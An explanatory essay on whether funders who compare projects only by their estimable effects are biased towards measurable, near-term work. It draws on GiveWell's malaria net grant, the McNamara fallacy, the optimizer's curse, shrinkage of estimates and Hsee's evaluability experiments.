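# Does judging projects only by their assessable effects favour near-term, measurable work?

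## Judging a project by only some of its effects

Foundations, aid agencies and research councils cannot fund every project they consider, and they often choose between projects by comparing only the effects that someone can estimate. Critics say this steers money and effort towards work with quick, countable results. They call the problem the streetlight effect or the McNamara fallacy, usually using the terms interchangeably. Whether the critics are right, and how much harm the practice does, varies a good deal between fields.

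A funder with a few hundred million dollars to spend on health in a poor country might receive two applications. One applicant wants to hand out insecticide-treated bed nets, which keep malaria-carrying mosquitoes off sleeping children. The other wants to campaign to reform the health ministry so that it budgets better, regulates private clinics and keeps competent staff.

In May 2026 GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar, approved a real grant for nets. It gave $276 million, its largest grant to date, for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), named after the charity that will buy the nets, puts the expected number of deaths averted at about 67,000. Such estimates draw on decades of trials. According to a pooled analysis cited in *Essential interventions for child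 health*, nets save about 5.5 lives a year for every 1,000 children they protect (95 per cent confidence interval 3.4 to 7.7).

Nobody can offer a number like that for the ministry. *Approaches, enablers and barriers to govern the private sector in health*, a 2024 review of research on poorer countries, covered 107 studies of how governments steer private health care. Most relied on interviews, documents or earlier literature, and the review found no robust evidence on how to do it. The case for reform is still serious. *Governance Roles and Capacities of Ministries of Health* points out that ministries hold a legal mandate over health that no other body shares. *Public administration and health system strengthening in low- and middle-income countries* (2026) describes a growing view among researchers that weak health systems stem from problems with governance and leadership as well as with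 money and buildings. A better ministry might improve every clinic in the country, but the campaign might also achieve nothing.

A death that nets prevent is an assessable effect, meaning one that the evaluator can estimate with the methods and time available. Any effect of the reform on the ministry's later decisions is, in this comparison, an unassessed effect, meaning one that is real or at least possible but left out of the evaluation. A funder who ranks the two proposals only by their assessable effects carries out a restricted evaluation. The nets rank higher in it because leaving out the reform's effects has the same result as counting them as zero.

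The nets have unassessed effects too. GiveWell itself is concerned that such a large grant may lead other funders to cut their malaria spending, and that scheduling more campaigns may overload the national malaria programme. The net grant could conceivably weaken part of the public health service that the rival proposal aims to strengthen, and the figure of 67,000 would not include that effect.

### What would have happened anyway

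An effect, in this sense, is the difference between what happens with the project and what would have happened without it, which evaluators call the counterfactual. For example, one GiveWell grant will buy up to 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits it with only about 46 million, the number that would not otherwise reach anyone. GiveWell expected that without the grant, the Global Fund, the world's largest malaria funder, would spend about $115 million on buying and delivering nets. With the grant, the Global Fund can spend roughly the same sum on delivery alone, so some of the nets GiveWell pays for replace ones the Global Fund would have bought. GiveWell's cost per additional net is about $6. Dividing the grant by all 92 million nets would give $3 and make the project look twice as cost-effective as it is.

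That counterfactual comes from the charity's projections and conversations with Global Fund staff, not from a trial. So even for a project with unusually good evidence, the calculations depend on a judgement about other people's behaviour.

Researchers can better estimate the effect of nets on health with a randomized trial, a study that assigns people or places to a programme by chance. Suppose they draw lots to decide which half of a few hundred villages get nets. Y(1) is a village's child death rate with nets, and Y(0) is its rate without them. The researchers see Y(1) in the villages that got nets and Y(0) in the rest, but never both in one village. Since only chance decided which villages got nets, the two groups should be alike on average in rainfall, wealth, distance from a clinic and everything else, including things nobody thought to record. The average Y(0) in the villages without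 nets therefore estimates what the average would have been in the other villages without nets, and the difference between the two groups' average death rates estimates the average effect. If, in a made-up example, 30 of every 1,000 children died in a year in the villages without nets and 25 in the villages with them, the estimate would be five lives saved per 1,000 children a year. The groups can still differ by chance, so the estimate comes with a confidence interval, which is narrower when the trial includes more villages.

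Trials also miss some effects. Mosquito nets protect some people who do not own one. *The fabric of life*, an essay on the past and future of mosquito nets, describes work in western Kenya that found benefits spreading to neighbouring sites outside the programme. If the comparison villages in a trial benefit too, their death rate also falls, and the difference between the groups understates the nets' effect on deaths.

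An effect can also be assessable without a randomised trial. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes a comparison of nearby households on opposite sides of a province border, where only one province had recently had a net campaign. Infections and the risk of child death were lower after a campaign. The comparison assumes that neighbours across a border are otherwise much the same, an assumption that random assignment would have made unnecessary. This makes it weaker evidence than a good trial, but it is still much better than having no evidence.

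### Where people search and what they conclude

The streetlight effect is searching where it is easiest to see rather than where the thing is most likely to be. The name comes from a joke that O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, traced to the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924. In the joke, a policeman finds a man groping on his hands and knees in Copley Square around midnight. The man lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue but is looking for it in Copley Square because the light is better there.

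The man in the joke knows where he dropped his wallet, but funders seldom know where the best project is. *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a short post on the blog The Universe of Disco, argues that searching under the lamp is self-deception if you know the wallet is in the dark alley, but a good way to start if you have no idea where it is, provided you search the alley afterwards. By that standard, a funder who looks first at projects with trials behind them has done nothing wrong. A critic would have to show either that the funder had reason to expect better projects among the untested ones, or that the funder never went on to consider them.

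A funder commits the McNamara fallacy when it measures what is easy to measure and then treats the rest as unimportant or unreal. This differs from the streetlight effect, which is searching only where it is easy to look, and a funder can make either mistake without the other. A funder that says "ministry reform may well matter more, but we only know how to judge nets" limits its search but doesn't dismiss reform. Another might consider every reform proposal in the country and then wrongly score each at zero because no trial supports it.

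### Yankelovich's four steps

Daniel Yankelovich, an American social scientist who studied public opinion, named the fallacy after Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Motor Company before he became US Secretary of Defense and brought his preference for statistics to the Vietnam War. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Daniel Yankelovich* reproduces the passage, which describes four successive steps into the fallacy, with a judgment on each.

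The first step is to measure whatever is easy to measure. Yankelovich rightly had no objection to this "as far as it goes", since counting nets, for example, does a ministry no harm.

In step two, the evaluator disregards what is hard to measure or gives it an arbitrary number, which Yankelovich called "artificial and misleading". This is too harsh as a general rule. Disregarding an effect is restricted evaluation, and it does no harm when the effect is small, when it is about equal for every option, or when the funder leaves it out of the calculation but considers it before deciding. Leaving an effect out of a sum also gives it a number, zero, which may be as arbitrary as any other. A rough estimate with stated reasons and a wide range is not arbitrary, and it is often the honest alternative.

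Step three, which Yankelovich called "blindness", is to presume that what is hard to measure is not very important. This is a mistake. An effect's importance depends on what happens to people, while instruments, budgets and deadlines determine how easily it can be measured, so ease of measurement tells an evaluator almost nothing about importance. If a large, careful study looked for an effect and found none, that is evidence that the effect is small, but anyone who takes step three assumes the same when nobody has looked and there is no such evidence. O'Mahony (2017), writing about hospital statistics and health service targets, reduces the whole fallacy to this step: "if it cannot be measured, it is not important".

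Step four is to say that what is hard to measure does not exist, which Yankelovich called "suicide". Logically, this is only a stronger version of step three, but in practice it also removes people's reason to build a better instrument for measuring the effect. An effect that they merely think minor stays on the list, and a better instrument might one day show that it matters.

Secondary accounts disagree about where the four steps first appeared in print. Some cite Yankelovich's 1972 book *Corporate Priorities*. Today in Science History cites an article, "Interpreting the New Life Styles", on page 26 of the trade magazine *Sales Management* for 15 November 1971. The earlier date has better support. Yankelovich had used the passage a month before, in a talk to the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October, and two unrelated records fit that account. *Role Conflict* (Nason and Armstrong,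 1972) mentions a speech he gave to the club, and *The Meaning of Marketing* (Zornow, 1971) is an address to the same club on the same day by the president of Kodak. The phrase became widely used much later, which Kelleher (2021), in *‘McNamara's’ and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*, credits to Charles Handy's 1994 management book *The Empty Raincoat*.

Yankelovich was addressing marketers and took his example from cars, although most retellings present the fallacy as a verdict on Vietnam. Jono recounts in *The McNamara Fallacy* that Yankelovich's firm had given Ford research on small cars that included both statistics and findings about what such cars meant to people. As the research went through the company, the findings about meaning dropped out and the less significant demographic figures stayed. A reply to a reader on Sketchplanations, the site that carries Jono's piece, also traces the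 name to Ford rather than the war.

### Measurable is not the same as near-term

Critics often say "measurable" and "short-term" in one breath. Plenty of near-term effects are hard to measure. If the reform campaign changes a minister's mind next Tuesday, the effect is immediate, and no survey will reliably detect it or say whether the campaign caused it. Some distant effects are easy. Whether a patient is alive twenty years after treatment takes one look at a register. Mrema, Okumu and colleagues (2023), in *Associations between the use of insecticide-treated nets in early childhood*, drew on 22 years of data from rural Tanzania to relate early net use to schooling, marriage and childbearing in early adulthood. None of those outcomes is hard to record. (Crediting them to the nets is harder, since this was not a trial, and families who used nets early may have differed in other ways.)

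Being near-term and being easy to measure tend to go together in practice, mostly because funders have deadlines. Someone who must decide this year can't assess a distant outcome, even one that is easy to measure, unless somebody began following people decades ago. Over decades, participants also move away and other causes accumulate. A funder can make survival at twenty years assessable by waiting, but waiting doesn't help with the minister's change of mind, which needs a better method of finding out why people decide as they do. A funder who is willing to wait may therefore avoid a bias towards near-term effects but still be biased towards measurable ones.

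### Three claims that critics run together

The complaint about measurable work usually contains three separate claims, and evidence for one of them often does duty for all three.

The first is that evaluations cover an unrepresentative set of projects. The economist Martin Ravallion has made this criticism of randomized trials in development economics, and health research gives it some support. *The global stock of research evidence relevant to health systems policymaking* (2013) found that systematic reviews, which pool the studies on a question, were relatively scarce on governance and finance, and for poorer countries. The thin evidence in the 2024 review of private health care suggests that the gap had not closed a decade later. Uneven coverage is not in itself a fault, since research is costly. The 2013 paper sensibly proposed checking whether the spread of reviews matched what policymakers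 wanted to know.

The second claim is that funders choose an unrepresentative set of projects because of what they can measure. The historian Jerry Muller, in the preface to the paperback of *The Tyranny of Metrics*, calls this "measurability bias", the tendency to prefer options simply because they are easier to measure, and gives an example from advertising. The main difficulty is showing that ease of measurement alone explains the preference. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* explains that GiveWell usually starts from academic studies, especially randomized trials, and then adjusts their results. One would expect that method to produce a portfolio that leans towards tested programmes. But if researchers mostly test programmes that already look promising, the funder may be following both quality and measurability, and a count of grants cannot show whether it chose the programmes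 only because they were easier to measure.

The third claim is that funders therefore make a worse choice, meaning that some available alternative would have done more good. This does not follow from the other two claims. Even if evaluations are lopsided and funders follow them without question, bed nets might still be the best option.

Critics can point to successes that a restricted evaluation would overlook. *Embedding health policy and systems research into decision-making processes* describes how Mexico and Thailand, on their way to national health insurance, relied on research organisations that were founded ten to twenty years before the reforms and whose staff met regularly with health ministers. An early evaluation of those organisations could not have counted the insurance schemes. But these are two of the most widely cited successes in the field, and nobody knows what either country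 would have done without its researchers. The same review found that evidence had shaped health governance elsewhere only in unusual circumstances. The two cases make the third claim plausible but provide little evidence of how often it is true.

Firmer evidence comes from genetics. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) tested whether early data can lead scientists away from better discoveries. Scientists gather data where they already expect results, which makes the effect of the data itself hard to isolate. The economists therefore used the fact that some human genes overlap with genes in laboratory mice. These genes are cheaper to study, so data on them accumulate for reasons of cost. Diseases with early evidence of a promising genetic target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases where the early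 efforts had failed. Researchers apparently stayed with a decent early find but looked elsewhere after a failure. Competition between researchers weakened the effect but did not remove it.

That loss is large and was measured, but it concerns scientists choosing genes, in a field where one can later check which diseases produced a breakthrough. A funder who chose nets over the ministry reform will probably never learn what the reform would have done.

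## When leaving effects out changes which project wins

The funder can still work out in advance how large the reform's unassessed effects would have to be to change the choice. A project's total value is A + U, where A is the value of its assessable effects and U is the value of its unassessed ones, both in the same unit and for the same amount of money. A restricted evaluation ranks projects by A alone, while someone who knew everything would rank them by A + U.

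Suppose project i beats project j in the restricted evaluation, so that A(i) is larger than A(j). Choosing i is a mistake if A(j) + U(j) is larger than A(i) + U(i). Putting the U terms on one side and the A terms on the other gives the condition for a wrong choice:

U(j) − U(i) > A(i) − A(j)

Leaving effects out changes which project wins only if the losing project's lead on unassessed effects is bigger than the winner's lead on assessable ones. The funder then gives up the difference between the two leads.

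Suppose a funder must choose between two invented projects. Project M, whose effects are mostly measurable, has A = 9 and U = 1, while Project H, whose effects are mostly hard to measure, has A = 4 and U = 16. M could stand for the bed nets and H for the ministry reform, though nobody knows the real figures. H is worth more overall because its lead of 15 on U exceeds M's lead of 5 on A. Under a restricted evaluation, which counts only A, the funder picks M, worth 10, over H, worth 20, and loses 10.

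The condition depends on the gap between projects, so a critic who shows only that one project has large unassessed effects has not shown that leaving them out changes which project wins. If M's unassessed effects were worth 12 instead of 1, M would beat H 21 to 20. The restricted evaluation would then miss more than half of M's value and still correctly rank M first.

### When the omission does no harm

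If U is the same for every project, the left side of the condition is zero, and the project with the highest A is the best.

The ranking also survives if U is proportional to A. Suppose every project's unassessed effects are worth half as much as its assessable ones. Each total is then 1.5 times A, and multiplying all the scores by 1.5 leaves their order alone. The scores are too low, which matters to someone deciding how much to give but not to someone deciding where to give it. (The exception is when every project does unassessed harm that outweighs its assessable benefits, which turns the ranking upside down.)

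Commenters on GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* (2013), a post about the further good that people do once a project has made them healthier or richer, discussed whether real projects behave like this. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that if solving one problem directly helps people ten times as much as solving another, we should expect ten times the indirect benefit too. He called the indirect benefit per unit of direct benefit the "flow-through ratio", and accepted that it would be higher for projects that help people who are well placed to help others.

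Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, answered with a made-up case. A donor can try to solve problem X, with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives, or problem Y, with a 0.1 per cent chance of saving a million. If only direct effects are counted, the expected number of lives saved (the number at stake times the chance of success) is 100 for X and 1,000 for Y. But each person saved has a 1 per cent chance of going on to tackle the remaining problem, with the same odds as the donor. Solving X would therefore lead about ten people to try to solve Y, and together they would have about a 1 per cent chance of saving the million.

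Karnofsky concluded that X was about ten times better than Y, but without accounting for the donor's 90 per cent chance of failing at X. With that chance included, X's indirect benefit is about 1,000 expected lives and Y's is about one, which brings the totals to roughly 1,100 and 1,001. Counting indirect effects therefore moves X from behind Y to slightly ahead.

Beckstead called the case unusual because solving Y would produce enough helpers to solve the only other problem a thousand times over, whereas the real world has plenty of problems left. A few days later, Beckstead conceded that it might fit all-or-nothing successes that are "extremely world-changing", and Karnofsky agreed that the model applied only to such successes. Neither offered data on the ratios for real projects. Proportionality is more plausible when comparing two health charities than when comparing a health charity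 with a political campaign.

Unassessed effects may also vary by chance. If U has the same average at every level of A, a funder that ranks projects by A will sometimes choose wrongly, but it could not have chosen better with what it knew. Its mistakes also will not favour any kind of project.

The tilt that critics describe appears when kinds of project differ in how much of their value an evaluator can assess. The assessable share is nine-tenths for M and one-fifth for H. If those shares are typical of the two kinds, a project like H has to be worth more than 4.5 times as much as a project like M to win. For example, if M is worth 10, its assessable value is 9, so H must be worth more than 45 for its assessable value to be higher. Projects of the same kind have similar shares, so ranking them by A works well. A funder can therefore use a restricted evaluation to choose between two net charities,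 but can make a serious mistake by using it to choose between nets and ministry reform, even before anyone changes their work to score better.

### The optimizer's curse

The obvious remedy is to estimate U, however roughly, and add it in. The best argument for caution is that rough estimates mislead people who choose the highest one. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, the highest will on average be too high, so the chosen option will on average disappoint.

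Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that the estimate for the project that looks best is, on average, at least as high as its true value. That project has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best project, and a true value no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the truly best project's error. The estimate for the truly best project is right on average, since nobody selected that project for its estimate, so the error on the project that looks best must average zero or more.

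The size of the error depends on how many projects compete and how noisy the estimates are. Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives a simplest case in which every project's true value is exactly zero. The estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve, so about two-thirds of the errors fall within one standard deviation of zero. The average disappointment, or how far the chosen project's true value falls below its estimate, is 0.56 standard deviations with two projects, 0.85 with three, 1.54 with ten and about 2 with thirty.

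Real differences between the projects reduce the disappointment, but by less than first reported. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects an error in the original paper's simulation. For three projects whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, up from 0.22 in the original paper, and the funder picks the right project 73 per cent of the time.

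Shared errors also weaken the curse. Suppose two equally good projects are each as likely to be overestimated as underestimated, always by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the funder picks the project with the higher estimate. If both estimates rest on the same doubtful assumption and always err together, the chance falls to 50 per cent and the chosen project's estimate is correct on average. Two net programmes may well share assumptions about malaria, but a net programme and a ministry reform probably share very few assumptions.

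A closely related effect, the winner's curse, occurs in auctions when bidders overestimate what they are buying. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review with figures from the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids totalled $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

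The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the chosen option may still have been the best choice on the evidence, even if its forecast was too optimistic. That is right when all the estimates are about equally noisy. When some are much noisier than others, the choice suffers too, because a large overestimate can rank a mediocre project first.

The blogger titotal simulated both situations in *The best cause will disappoint you*. In the first, the true effects of 30 projects averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. The leading project's estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, but that project was actually the best of the 30 slightly more than half the time.

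Then titotal made 15 of the projects "speculative": the errors in their estimates were four times as large, but their true effects were no better or worse on average. A funder who took the estimates at face value chose a speculative project 93 per cent of the time, which was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives.

This simulation supports funders who stick to well-tested projects. But titotal assumed that speculative projects are no better on average, which critics of restricted evaluation dispute. If speculative projects saved about 78 more lives per million dollars on average, and titotal's other figures stayed the same, the best-looking speculative project would match the best-looking tested one. That is a moderate difference, less than one standard deviation of the true effects.

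### Shrinking an estimate instead of deleting it

Karnofsky had made a similar argument in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), against donors who multiply together a string of guesses and give to whichever charity gets the highest figure. Karnofsky compared a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more, despite its lower average.

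The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handled this problem by treating each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. The same formula gives the new restaurant 3.97 and the old one 4.70. Three good reviews raise a restaurant only slightly above the average, while the ten extra reviews have little effect on a restaurant with 200.

Karnofsky's general version starts from a prior, which is what someone believes about projects of a certain kind before seeing an estimate for a particular one. If both the prior and the estimate's errors follow bell curves, the best guess is a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean. The weight on the estimate is s² / (s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of true values in the prior and e is the standard deviation of the errors. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. Smith and Winkler proposed the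 same remedy for the optimizer's curse and described it as "disciplined skepticism".

The formula sharply discounts extravagant claims. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X but could easily be wrong by X. The adjusted value is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so the larger claim ends up worth less. Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with the charity adviser Giving What We Can, objected in the comments that bell-curve priors are wrong for such cases. A prior that gives extreme values more probability would shrink huge claims less.

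Ord agreed with the main point about shrinkage and added that it works in both directions. Someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next, because the population average is 100. Likewise, Ord said, an estimate below the average for its kind should go up. Being cautious about an uncertain effect therefore means moving the estimate towards what similar projects usually achieve, which is zero only if they usually achieve nothing.

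Karnofsky did not defend restricted evaluation either. In a later comment on the GiveWell post, he rejected the idea that an evaluator can use the quantifiable part of a project's value as its expected value as long as the rest seems equally likely to be good or bad. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013) raises a related problem. If an evaluator assumes that effects of unknown sign cancel out, the verdict can reverse depending on where the evaluator stops counting.

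The example of M and H shows the difference between shrinking an estimate and deleting it. Suppose that M's figures are known, but the 16 for H's unassessed effects, U, is only an expert's estimate, with an error standard deviation of 8. The funder believes that the unassessed effects of projects like H are worth 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The expert's estimate then gets a weight of 4² / (4² + 8²) = 0.2, so the funder should put U at 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 6 = 8. This makes H worth 12, so it still beats M, but by 2 instead of 10.

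A second funder expects less of such projects and thinks their unassessed effects are worth 2 on average. The same calculation then gives U = 4.8, which makes H worth 8.8, so M wins. Both funders read the same expert's report and handled it correctly, but they disagree about what this class of project usually achieves. The choice switches from M to H when the prior mean rises above 3.5.

A restricted evaluation amounts to setting U to zero. A funder with this estimate would arrive at zero only if its prior mean were −4, which means believing that projects like H usually do substantial harm that nobody measures. A funder with no estimate should use its prior mean for U. The first funder's prior mean is 6, which puts H level with M at 10.

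Better evidence can settle the disagreement. Karnofsky gave more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support, and the model shows why. If four experts with independent errors give estimates that average 16, the standard deviation of the average's error is 4, half that of a single estimate. The weight on the estimate rises to 0.5, U becomes 11 for the first funder and 9 for the second, and both choose H. Four experts who all rely on the same study would reduce the error much less.

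Choosing the prior is the hard part in practice. Karnofsky asked whether one should compare a deworming charity with the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and pointed out that nobody has those averages. David Barry, a reader of the post, showed how much the result depends on the prior. He started from a published estimate of about $100 per life saved for one type of deworming and assumed that it came from the top 5 per cent of charities doing that work. The typical cost per life saved is then about $260 if the middle 95 per cent of those charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, and about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

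The errors are just as hard to estimate. As titotal notes, evaluators see only estimates, which mix true differences with errors, and they will correct too much if they treat shared errors as independent. They can also count the same doubt twice, for example by shrinking a figure that already includes a discount, as GiveWell's deworming figure does. The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which covers choosing among options tested in experiments, finds that the best method depends on which of three objectives the decision-maker has.

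Karnofsky thought these difficulties were so great that a formula would often do worse than an openly stated intuition, because the formula "omits a huge amount of information". His worry about false precision is reasonable, but an evaluation restricted to assessable effects omits even more, because it leaves out how similar projects turned out.

Shrinkage still favours measurable work to some extent. In titotal's simulation, shrinking the estimates saved more lives than taking them at face value or ignoring the speculative projects, and it led to the choice of a well-tested project 90 per cent of the time. When two kinds of project are equally good on average, a careful funder will mostly choose the better-measured kind, because the funder can tell which of those projects are good.

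### Benefits that arrive after the evaluation

The bias towards near-term work is a special case of the same model. Suppose an evaluator judges every project at a fixed date. A is the sum of the benefits up to that date, and U is the sum of the benefits after it. The evaluator counts only A and treats U as zero, even if the later benefits will be easy to measure when they come.

For example, a quick project produces benefits of 10 a year for three years and then stops. A slow project produces nothing for three years and then 6 a year from year 4 to year 20. Over their whole lives, the quick project produces 30 and the slow one 102. An evaluator who counts only the benefits delivered by the end of year 5 credits the quick project with its full 30 and the slow one with 12, leaving out the slow project's other 90. The quick project therefore wins by 18, and a funder who chooses it over the slow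 one forgoes 72 in benefits.

The ranking depends on the evaluation date. At the end of year 3, the slow project scores zero, the same as a failed project. The two projects have equal scores in year 8, and from year 9 onwards the evaluation ranks them correctly. If both projects had delivered the same fraction of their benefits by year 5, the early date would not have changed the ranking, because U would have been proportional to A.

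A funder may have good reasons to value later benefits less, such as the chance that a project will collapse or that the problem will go away by itself. The usual way to allow for this is to discount benefits by a fixed percentage per year. At 5 per cent, the quick project is worth about 27 and the slow one about 58. The rate would have to reach nearly 16 per cent before the quick project was worth more. Stopping the count at year 5 is much cruder, because it gives a benefit in year 5 full weight and the same benefit in year 6 none.

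By year 5 the slow project is 18 behind, but it produces 6 a year, so it needs three more years to catch up. A funder deciding in year 5 which project to renew only has to judge whether projects of that kind usually last longer than that, and does not have to forecast as far as year 20.

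## Experiments on choosing by what is easy to judge

The calculations in the last section depend on funders giving proper weight to any figure they have for an effect. Psychologists have tested whether people do this, mostly by asking students to price everyday goods. People often neglect a figure that matters because they can't tell whether it is good or bad, and instead base their decision on something less important that they know how to judge.

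Evaluability is how easily a person can tell whether a given value of an attribute is good or bad. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Christopher Hsee (1996) proposed that people give little weight to an attribute that is hard to judge on its own when they see one option at a time (separate evaluation). They give it more weight when they see two options side by side (joint evaluation), because they can compare the two.

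An attribute can be hard to judge even when someone has measured it exactly. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the example of a traveller who learns that a hotel room in an unfamiliar country costs $50 but doesn't know whether that is a good price. A donor who reads that a charity prevents a death for every $5,000 may be in the same position. The bias in these experiments therefore arises among assessable effects, even when no effect has been left out.

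### Two music dictionaries

Hsee asked 116 students to imagine they were music students with $10 to $50 to spend on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students, chosen at random, read about both dictionaries, and the rest read about only one. All wrote down what they would pay.

Read the Sequences' *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)* gives the average prices students offered. Those who saw only one dictionary offered $24 if it was the smaller and $20 if it was the larger. Those who saw both offered $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger.

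The number of entries should matter more to a dictionary's users than the condition of its cover. But few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, while a torn cover is easy to recognise as a defect. Students who saw both dictionaries could at least tell that one had twice as many entries as the other.

The $4 gap between the two groups of students who each saw only one dictionary is weak evidence by itself, since a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The change in preference between the two conditions is much harder to attribute to chance (p < .001).

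A second study showed a clearer gap in separate evaluation. Students set a salary for a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 to the more experienced one and $32,700 to the one with better grades. Students who saw both offered $33,200 to the more experienced one and $31,200 to the other. Hsee also asked the students who saw one candidate how well they could judge each attribute, on a scale from 1 to 4. Their ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for KY experience, so they had given less weight to the attribute they found harder to judge.

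### Telling people what is normal

If people neglect a figure because they don't know what is normal, telling them what is normal should correct the mistake. Hsee tested this on 202 students with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003 per cent sound distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01 per cent. All the students knew that lower distortion meant better sound. Those who saw only one player offered $212 if it was the better-sounding one and $256 if it was the one that held more discs.

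Hsee told other students that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent. Those who saw only one player offered $222 for the better-sounding one and $177 for the other, so knowing the range reversed the order of the offers even without a side-by-side comparison.

Hsee and colleagues later found that the effect depends on how much people know about the scale. They asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on her score in an invented exam. Students who knew nothing about the scores gave her 5.13 on average if she had scored 1,100 and 5.84 if she had scored 1,400. Students who knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best gave her 3.04 and 8.30. Those who knew only that the average was 1,250 mostly sorted scores into good and bad, rating 1,300 about the same as 1,400, and 1,100 about the same as 1,200.

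The first of these groups resembles a donor who has never seen a cost-effectiveness estimate. Hsee and colleagues use the same idea to explain a survey that asked people how much they would pay to stop birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. Each person saw only one number of birds, and the average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The exam study suggests that a comparison or some background on bird deaths might have made people more sensitive to the number, but the survey did not test this.

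Hsee and Zhang (2010), in *General Evaluability Theory*, extended the hypothesis to any quantity people care about. They argued that people respond to differences in a quantity if at least one of three conditions holds: they see several values together, they know the scale, or they have an innate sense of which values are good or bad, as they do for temperature. Nobody is born with a sense of how many lives a dollar should save, so by this theory a donor needs either a comparison or some knowledge of what other charities achieve.

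### More dishes for less money

In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) showed that people can even prefer an option that is worse in every way that matters. Students imagined buying dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 pieces plus 8 cups, 2 of them broken, and 8 saucers, 7 of them broken, so a buyer who threw out the broken pieces would have 31 good ones.

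Students who saw only one set offered $32.69 for the smaller set and $23.25 for the larger one. Those who saw both offered $29.70 for the smaller and $32.03 for the larger. Hsee's explanation is that students did not know whether 24 or 31 was a good number of pieces, but did know that a set with broken pieces was a bad one. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) describes a similar result with baseball cards, where people who see only one packet tend to value ten good cards more than ten good cards plus three poorer ones. A funder may make the same mistake by thinking less of an organisation with 31 successes and 9 failures than of one with 24 successes and no failures.

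The separate-evaluation result has replicated well. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *“Less Is Better” in Separate Evaluations Versus “More Is Better” in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three of Hsee's 1998 studies with 403 people. They measured each effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. For the dinnerware study, d was 0.76 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.50 to 1.02), compared with 0.97 in the original. In the scarf study, people thought a friend who gave them a $45 scarf was more generous than one who gave them a $55 coat, because $45 is a lot for a scarf. The d was 0.99, compared with 0.70 in the original. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, ran the scarf study with more than 7,000 people around the world and found a d of 0.78.

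The joint-evaluation result has held up less well. People in the 2023 replication who saw both dinnerware sets barely preferred the larger one. The effect was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.23, so they may have had no preference. This figure is the average difference between each person's two prices, divided by the standard deviation of those differences, so it is not directly comparable with the original 0.37. The preference for the larger of two ice cream servings was clearer, at 0.33.

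SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk about the replication, suggests that Hsee's explanation may be wrong. If people undervalue the larger set only because they can't judge the number of pieces, they should prefer it once they can compare the two sets. Perhaps some people dislike buying broken crockery, however many good pieces come with it. The weak result matters more to funders than the theory does, because it suggests that showing people two options together does not reliably lead them to choose the better one.

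### Overhead and lives saved

Many donors judge a charity by its overhead ratio, the share of its spending that goes on administration and fundraising. *Quantitative biases (the 'distorted altruist')*, a review of research on giving, uses invented figures to show how this can mislead. In its example, sending a poor child in Chicago to a summer programme costs £4,000 in fees and £500 in administration, an overhead ratio of 11 per cent. A year of school for a poor child in Ghana costs £300 plus £100 in administration, a ratio of 25 per cent. The £4,500 that sends one child to the summer programme would pay for a year of school for eleven children in Ghana, even though the Ghanaian programme's higher overhead ratio makes it look more wasteful.

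Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, tested whether donors favour charities with low overhead because overhead is easier to judge than cost-effectiveness. The first study showed people a charity with high overhead that saved more lives for the money, a charity with low overhead that saved fewer, or both. People who saw only one charity were willing to give more if its overhead was low, regardless of how many lives it saved. Those who saw both based their donations on cost-effectiveness.

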